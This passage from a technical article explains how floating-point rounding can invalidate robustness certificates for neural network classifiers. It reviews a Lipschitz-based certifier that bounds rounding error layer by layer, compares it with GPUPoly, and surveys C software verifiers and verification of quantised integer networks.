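In 2025 James Tobler, Hira Syeda and Toby Murray published a certifier of this kind with a machine-checked proof that it is sound for the real-number network. It calculates in exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. The network still rounds when it runs, but the certifier's check might be loose enough that this rounding doesn't invalidate its certificates. Loose bounds had protected CROWN in this way from Jia and Rinard's borderline images.

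Murray searched for counterexamples on the certifier's three original networks, which classify MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and Fashion MNIST clothing images. The first search, which could use any 32-bit input and any radius, stopped after finding 30 false certificates for each network, but their radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. When the same networks ran in 16 bits, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009.

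The second search was for failures that a user might notice. It started from test images certified at the standard radii, 0.3 for MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10, and looked within those radii for ordinary images, with whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, that the network classified differently. It found none.

Murray then took the position of a hostile supplier and altered the weights to amplify the rounding errors, by a factor of about a million on MNIST. Each network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the certifier went on certifying as before, because the real-number networks had hardly changed. This time the second search succeeded at the standard radii:

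| Altered network | False certificates found | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24 of 9,549 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 370 | 7.9% |

The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher. The certifier cannot distinguish the altered networks from the unaltered ones because it does not check the size of the rounding errors.

### Why a larger L is no remedy

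A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change, but rounding makes the output jump. When x1 = 1 and x2 = 2⁻²⁴ in the example network, z1 = 1 + 2⁻²⁴ is a tie in 32-bit arithmetic and rounds down to 1. Increasing x2 by only 2⁻⁴⁷, to the next 32-bit value, makes z1 round up to 1 + 2⁻²³. If the machine subtracts a1 and then a2 from 2.5, the computed margin falls by 2⁻²³.

The margin therefore changes by 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as much as the input. An L that large would certify the origin only to a radius of about 0.00000015. But the jump is tiny, so it makes more sense to account for its size than for its rate of change.

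Murray keeps the L of the real-number network and computes two further numbers. E_centre limits how far the computed margin can be from the exact one at the original input x, and E_ball does the same for every input x′ within the radius. The proof then goes from the computed network to the exact one and back:

```
computed margin at x'  ≥  exact margin at x' - E_ball
                       ≥  exact margin at x - L·ε - E_ball
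                       ≥  computed margin at x - E_centre - L·ε - E_ball
```

If the last line is positive for every rival class, the deployed network gives the same answer for every input in the ball. The second step uses L only for the exact network, where L is valid.

### Bounding the rounding layer by layer

To find E_ball, the certifier tracks two numbers through the network. One is r, the greatest length that a layer's list of outputs can have for any input in the ball. The other is D, the greatest distance between the computed list and the exact one. For a layer with n inputs, leaving out terms that are negligible in 32 bits, the rules are:

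```
new r = ‖W‖·r + ‖b‖
new D = ‖W‖·D + (n + 1)·u·‖ |W| ‖·r + u·‖b‖
```

Here u is the largest relative error of one operation, 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic, and |W| is the matrix of absolute values of the entries of W. The first term of D is the error inherited from earlier layers. The other terms are errors introduced in this layer, which grow with the number of terms in each sum and with the size of the numbers.

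For the ball of radius 1 around the origin, the example starts with r = 1, and with D = 0 because the machine receives the input exactly. The spectral norm of |W| is 2, so after the first layer D is 3 × u × 2 = 6u. A similar calculation for the two output scores gives an E_ball of about 17u and an E_centre of 2.5u. Their sum is about 0.0000012, which is less than the 0.5 that the real-number check left to spare, so the certificate holds for the 32-bit network too.

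The method can reject a correct certificate. If the constant is 2.00000024, the first 32-bit number above 2, the real-number check passes by 0.00000024. That is less than the allowance for rounding, so the new check fails. But the computed sum a1 + a2 never exceeds 2 in this ball, so the certificate would have been correct.

The allowance also covers every order in which a machine might add the terms of a sum. For 2⁵³ plus nine ones in 64-bit arithmetic, where DeepZ's allowance was too small, this one is slightly more than 10, which covers the 9 that a machine can lose to rounding. For a network built around such sums, however, the allowance may be so large that nothing can be certified.

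None of this holds if a number becomes too large for the format, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in 32 bits, because the machine then returns infinity and the error is unbounded. Before computing D for a layer, the certifier checks that no product or sum in that layer can reach that size for any input in the ball. The check uses r and D from the previous layer, starting with D = 0 at the input, so the argument isn't circular.

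### The cost in certified images

Subtracting an allowance from every margin loses some certificates. Murray measured the loss on six networks and compared it with that of GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors that belongs to the ERAN collection of verifiers from ETH Zürich. All figures except the radius are percentages of the test set, and those after the accuracy column are verified robust accuracy:

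| Network | ℓ2 radius | Ordinary accuracy | Lipschitz, real-number | Lipschitz, 32-bit | Lipschitz, 32-bit with measurements | GPUPoly, real-number | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.40 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.10 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.74 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
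| EMNIST, 62 kinds of character | 0.3 | 83.07 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 kinds of character | 0.3 | 83.59 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |
| HIGGS, particle physics | 0.1 | 71.91 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 | – | – |

The measurements come from also running the network in 64 bits, which a developer can do before deployment. At the original input, the difference between the 32-bit and 64-bit results measures the actual rounding error, up to the far smaller error of the 64-bit run. The 64-bit run also gives the norm of each layer's output vector. The certifier adds the most that a move of ε could contribute to this norm and uses the sum in place of r, which otherwise assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as possible.

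On CIFAR-10 the measurements recover more than half of the loss, but the remaining 8.4 points are still the largest loss in the table. The loss is large because the inputs are large relative to the radius. Rounding errors grow with the size of the inputs, whereas L·ε grows with the radius. The starting value of r is 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST network. On average, the allowance for rounding was slightly larger than L·ε on CIFAR-10 but only 8% of it on EMNIST. Before any measurements, rounding reduced the share of certified inputs by 27.2 points on CIFAR-10 and only 1.2 points on EMNIST. The two networks have the same hidden layers, so network size does not explain the difference.

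Width also matters, but less. When Murray widened the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer, the share of inputs lost to rounding rose from 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points. Using measurements kept the loss to at most 1.4 points.

GPUPoly's 32-bit figures overstate what the tool can certify. The released version can analyse 32-bit networks, but it also does its own calculations in 32 bits, and it certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks. Murray therefore changed it to calculate in 64 bits while allowing for 32-bit errors in the network's multiplications. The modified tool doesn't fully allow for 32-bit errors in the additions, so its results are not a sound guarantee for the deployed network. It also checks a smaller region, an ℓ∞ box inside the ℓ2 ball.

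GPUPoly still loses most of its certificates on three networks. It widens its bounds slightly at every multiplication, and these increases accumulate as it substitutes one layer into another. The Lipschitz method subtracts its whole allowance once, from the final margin. It was also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, while the modified GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

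The comparison is biased in the other direction, because training kept L small in all six networks. Ordinary networks can have an L so large that the check certifies nothing, with or without rounding.

Neither tool loses any certificates to rounding in 64-bit arithmetic, but neither certifies anything in 16-bit arithmetic. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the unit roundoff u is 2⁻¹¹ in half precision. Rounding errors compound over a sum of that length, so the allowance for them is (1 + u)³⁰⁷² − 1, or about 3.5, times the sum of the absolute values of the terms.

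### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The new certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches, and on the altered networks it certified nothing at the standard radii. But its guarantee assumes a dense network, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, and an activation function that doesn't round, such as ReLU. Murray thinks convolutions are probably covered already, and expects that shortcut connections and smooth activation functions would each need one more error term.

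The machine also has to round the result of each operation to the nearest floating-point number and keep extremely small results instead of replacing them with zero. TensorFlow replaces them with zero in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and Murray found no supported way to prevent it. The experiments therefore used a simple program that performs one operation at a time. An extended version of the theory covers machines that replace small results with zero, with almost no penalty in 32-bit arithmetic, but so far it has only been proved on paper. Further work is needed to cover routines that fuse several operations or add 16-bit products in a 32-bit total.

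Murray proved the main theory in Rocq, a theorem prover. The proof assumes that the machine adds from left to right, so the claim about all other orders of addition relies on a standard result in numerical analysis. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python that nobody has formally verified. It reproduces the verified certifier's results on the three original networks, which is good evidence that it is correct but does not prove it.

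The certifier's own arithmetic is exact except when it computes spectral norms. The 2025 certifier used fractions for these too, so computing them took tens of hours on CIFAR-10. Murray runs the large matrix products in 64-bit arithmetic, bounds their rounding errors and adds the bounds to the estimate. The calculation now takes 19.5 seconds, and its results differ from the exact method's by less than one part in ten billion.

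### Adding rounding to a complete verifier

A Lipschitz check is incomplete. For 20.5% of CIFAR-10 test images, the real-number check gives no certificate and strong attacks find no adversarial example. A complete verifier could settle these cases, and in principle it can also account for rounding.

FMIPVerify, which Yang and colleagues published in 2024, is a mixed-integer verifier of this kind. It represents each rounded result by an interval of real numbers. In the example network, the equation z1 = x1 + x2 could become two inequalities that let z1 differ from x1 + x2 by up to 0.00000012. The solver would then have to resolve differences that small, but Gurobi's default tolerance is about eight times larger. According to Murray, the published tests of FMIPVerify used MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, and networks about a tenth the size of those in the table above.

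Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, point out that verifiers with carefully rounded intervals often pass difficult cases to a MILP solver, where they may lose soundness. Their own approach doesn't use a MILP solver. PyRAT rounds its intervals outward on CPUs, but its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which cannot control the direction of rounding.

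Their solver, JET, rounds intervals outward on a graphics processor and splits the input region where necessary. It also runs the intervals backwards from the output. In the example network, a counterexample needs a1 + a2 ≥ 2.5:

1. Neither neuron can exceed 2, so each must be at least 0.5.
2. If z1 and z2 are both at least 0.5, then x1 is at least 0 and x2 lies between −0.5 and 0.5.
3. Now z1 and z2 are at most 1.5, so each neuron must be at least 1.
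4. This forces x2 to be 0, which limits each neuron to 1 and their sum to 2. No counterexample exists.

Intervals alone prove the specification without any splitting, although they failed on this network when run forwards. But the equations in JET describe the real-number network, so JET guards against rounding errors in the verifier, not those that occur when the network is executed.

The Szeged group, which includes Szász and Zombori, has announced two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that are meant to cover every order of addition. In February 2026, Szász claimed that these were the only verifiers that could bound the group's own environment-dependent networks, and said the work was being prepared for publication. Nobody can rely on that claim until the method has been published and independently tested.

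### Verifying the program itself

A C program specifies details that a network file does not, such as the order of most operations. The expression `2.5f - a1 - a2` subtracts the two neurons' values one at a time, while `2.5f - (a1 + a2)` adds them first. A verifier that follows the rules of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic should refute "f is at least 0.5" for the first version of the example network and prove it for the second.

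General-purpose software verifiers already analyse C programs in this way. Many translate the program into a logical formula about individual bits and use a solver to check whether any input leads to an error. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 tasks, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. About half of the specifications are true. For functions of a single 32-bit number, the researchers found the right answer by trying all four billion inputs, and many of the networks have a known answer by design.

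Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per task:

| Tool | Correct answers | False alarms | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the wrong answers were false alarms, which a user can expose by running the program on the reported input. Many came from tasks that call C's mathematical library, whose functions, such as the exponential, can behave differently across systems. When the researchers supplied source code for these functions, CBMC and Pinaka gave far fewer wrong answers on those tasks, eliminating nearly all of them, while still solving most of the tasks they had solved correctly before. ESBMC solved fewer tasks, probably because it had more code to analyse.

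Size is the greater obstacle. On average, the tools answered 42% of the single-layer tasks correctly, but fewer than 10% in every group of complete networks. One group consists of networks designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its true specifications follow almost immediately from that fact. ESBMC, which analyses the program bit by bit and cannot use this mathematical argument, proved none of them for networks with more than four neurons per layer.

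Manino and colleagues also translated some specifications from the neural network competition into C. In two of the 208 cases that competition tools had refuted, none of the known counterexamples worked on the C program. A proof or refutation for the real-number network can thus be wrong for a particular implementation.

Publishing the tasks helped to correct the tools. An earlier edition of the tasks revealed a mistake in one of ESBMC's algorithms, unrelated to floating-point arithmetic, and the number of wrong answers fell from 295 to zero in the next version. Progress since then has been uneven. The 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and no wrong ones.

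### Networks that compute with integers

Many small devices run *quantised* networks, which use integers of perhaps 8 or 16 bits in place of floating-point numbers. In the usual scheme, *fixed-point arithmetic*, an integer k stands for k/2ᶠ, where F is the number of binary digits after the point. With F = 2, the number 6.125 is multiplied by 4 to give 24.5, which is rounded down to 24, and 24 stands for 6.0.

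Integer addition gives the same result in any order, provided no intermediate total overflows, so integer arithmetic removes the main cause of differences between machines. It still requires rounding, because multiplying two fixed-point numbers doubles the number of digits after the point, and the machine has to discard some of them after each layer.

Quantisation can also make a true specification false. If the constant in the example network is 2.1, the minimum margin in real arithmetic is 0.1. With F = 2, the constant becomes 8, which stands for 2. At x = (1, 0), both neurons output 4, which stands for 1, and the margin is 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. A tie counts as a failure, so a proof about the original network doesn't apply to the quantised one.

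A *bit-exact* encoding describes the integer calculation itself, including the digits it discards. The first verifiers for fixed-point networks used SMT solvers for bit-vectors, which treat each number as a string of bits. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas) instead translates the calculation into a mixed-integer programme. Rounding down fits this form well because the result of rounding v down is the only integer y with v − 1 < y ≤ v.

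Mistry and colleagues report that their method solved significantly more instances than the bit-vector solvers on most benchmarks, and usually took about a tenth of the time on instances that both solved. But it relies on Gurobi, which itself computes in floating point, so its answers can be wrong even though the encoding is exact.

In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021), Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić proved that verifying integer networks is PSPACE-hard in general when the specification may also refer to individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger. If they are right, this problem is harder than the NP-complete problem of verifying a real-number ReLU network, even though an integer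 network has only finitely many inputs.

The theorem depends on treating the number of bits per integer as part of the input, written in binary. A 30-digit binary number can then specify integers up to a billion bits long, so even writing down a counterexample may take exponentially many steps. With 8-bit integers, a counterexample is a short list of small numbers that anyone can check by running the network, so the problem is in NP.

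The theorem therefore doesn't explain why bit-exact verification is slow for the formats that real devices use. One practical reason is that each rounding step adds an integer for the solver to determine, even for neurons whose ReLU is stable.
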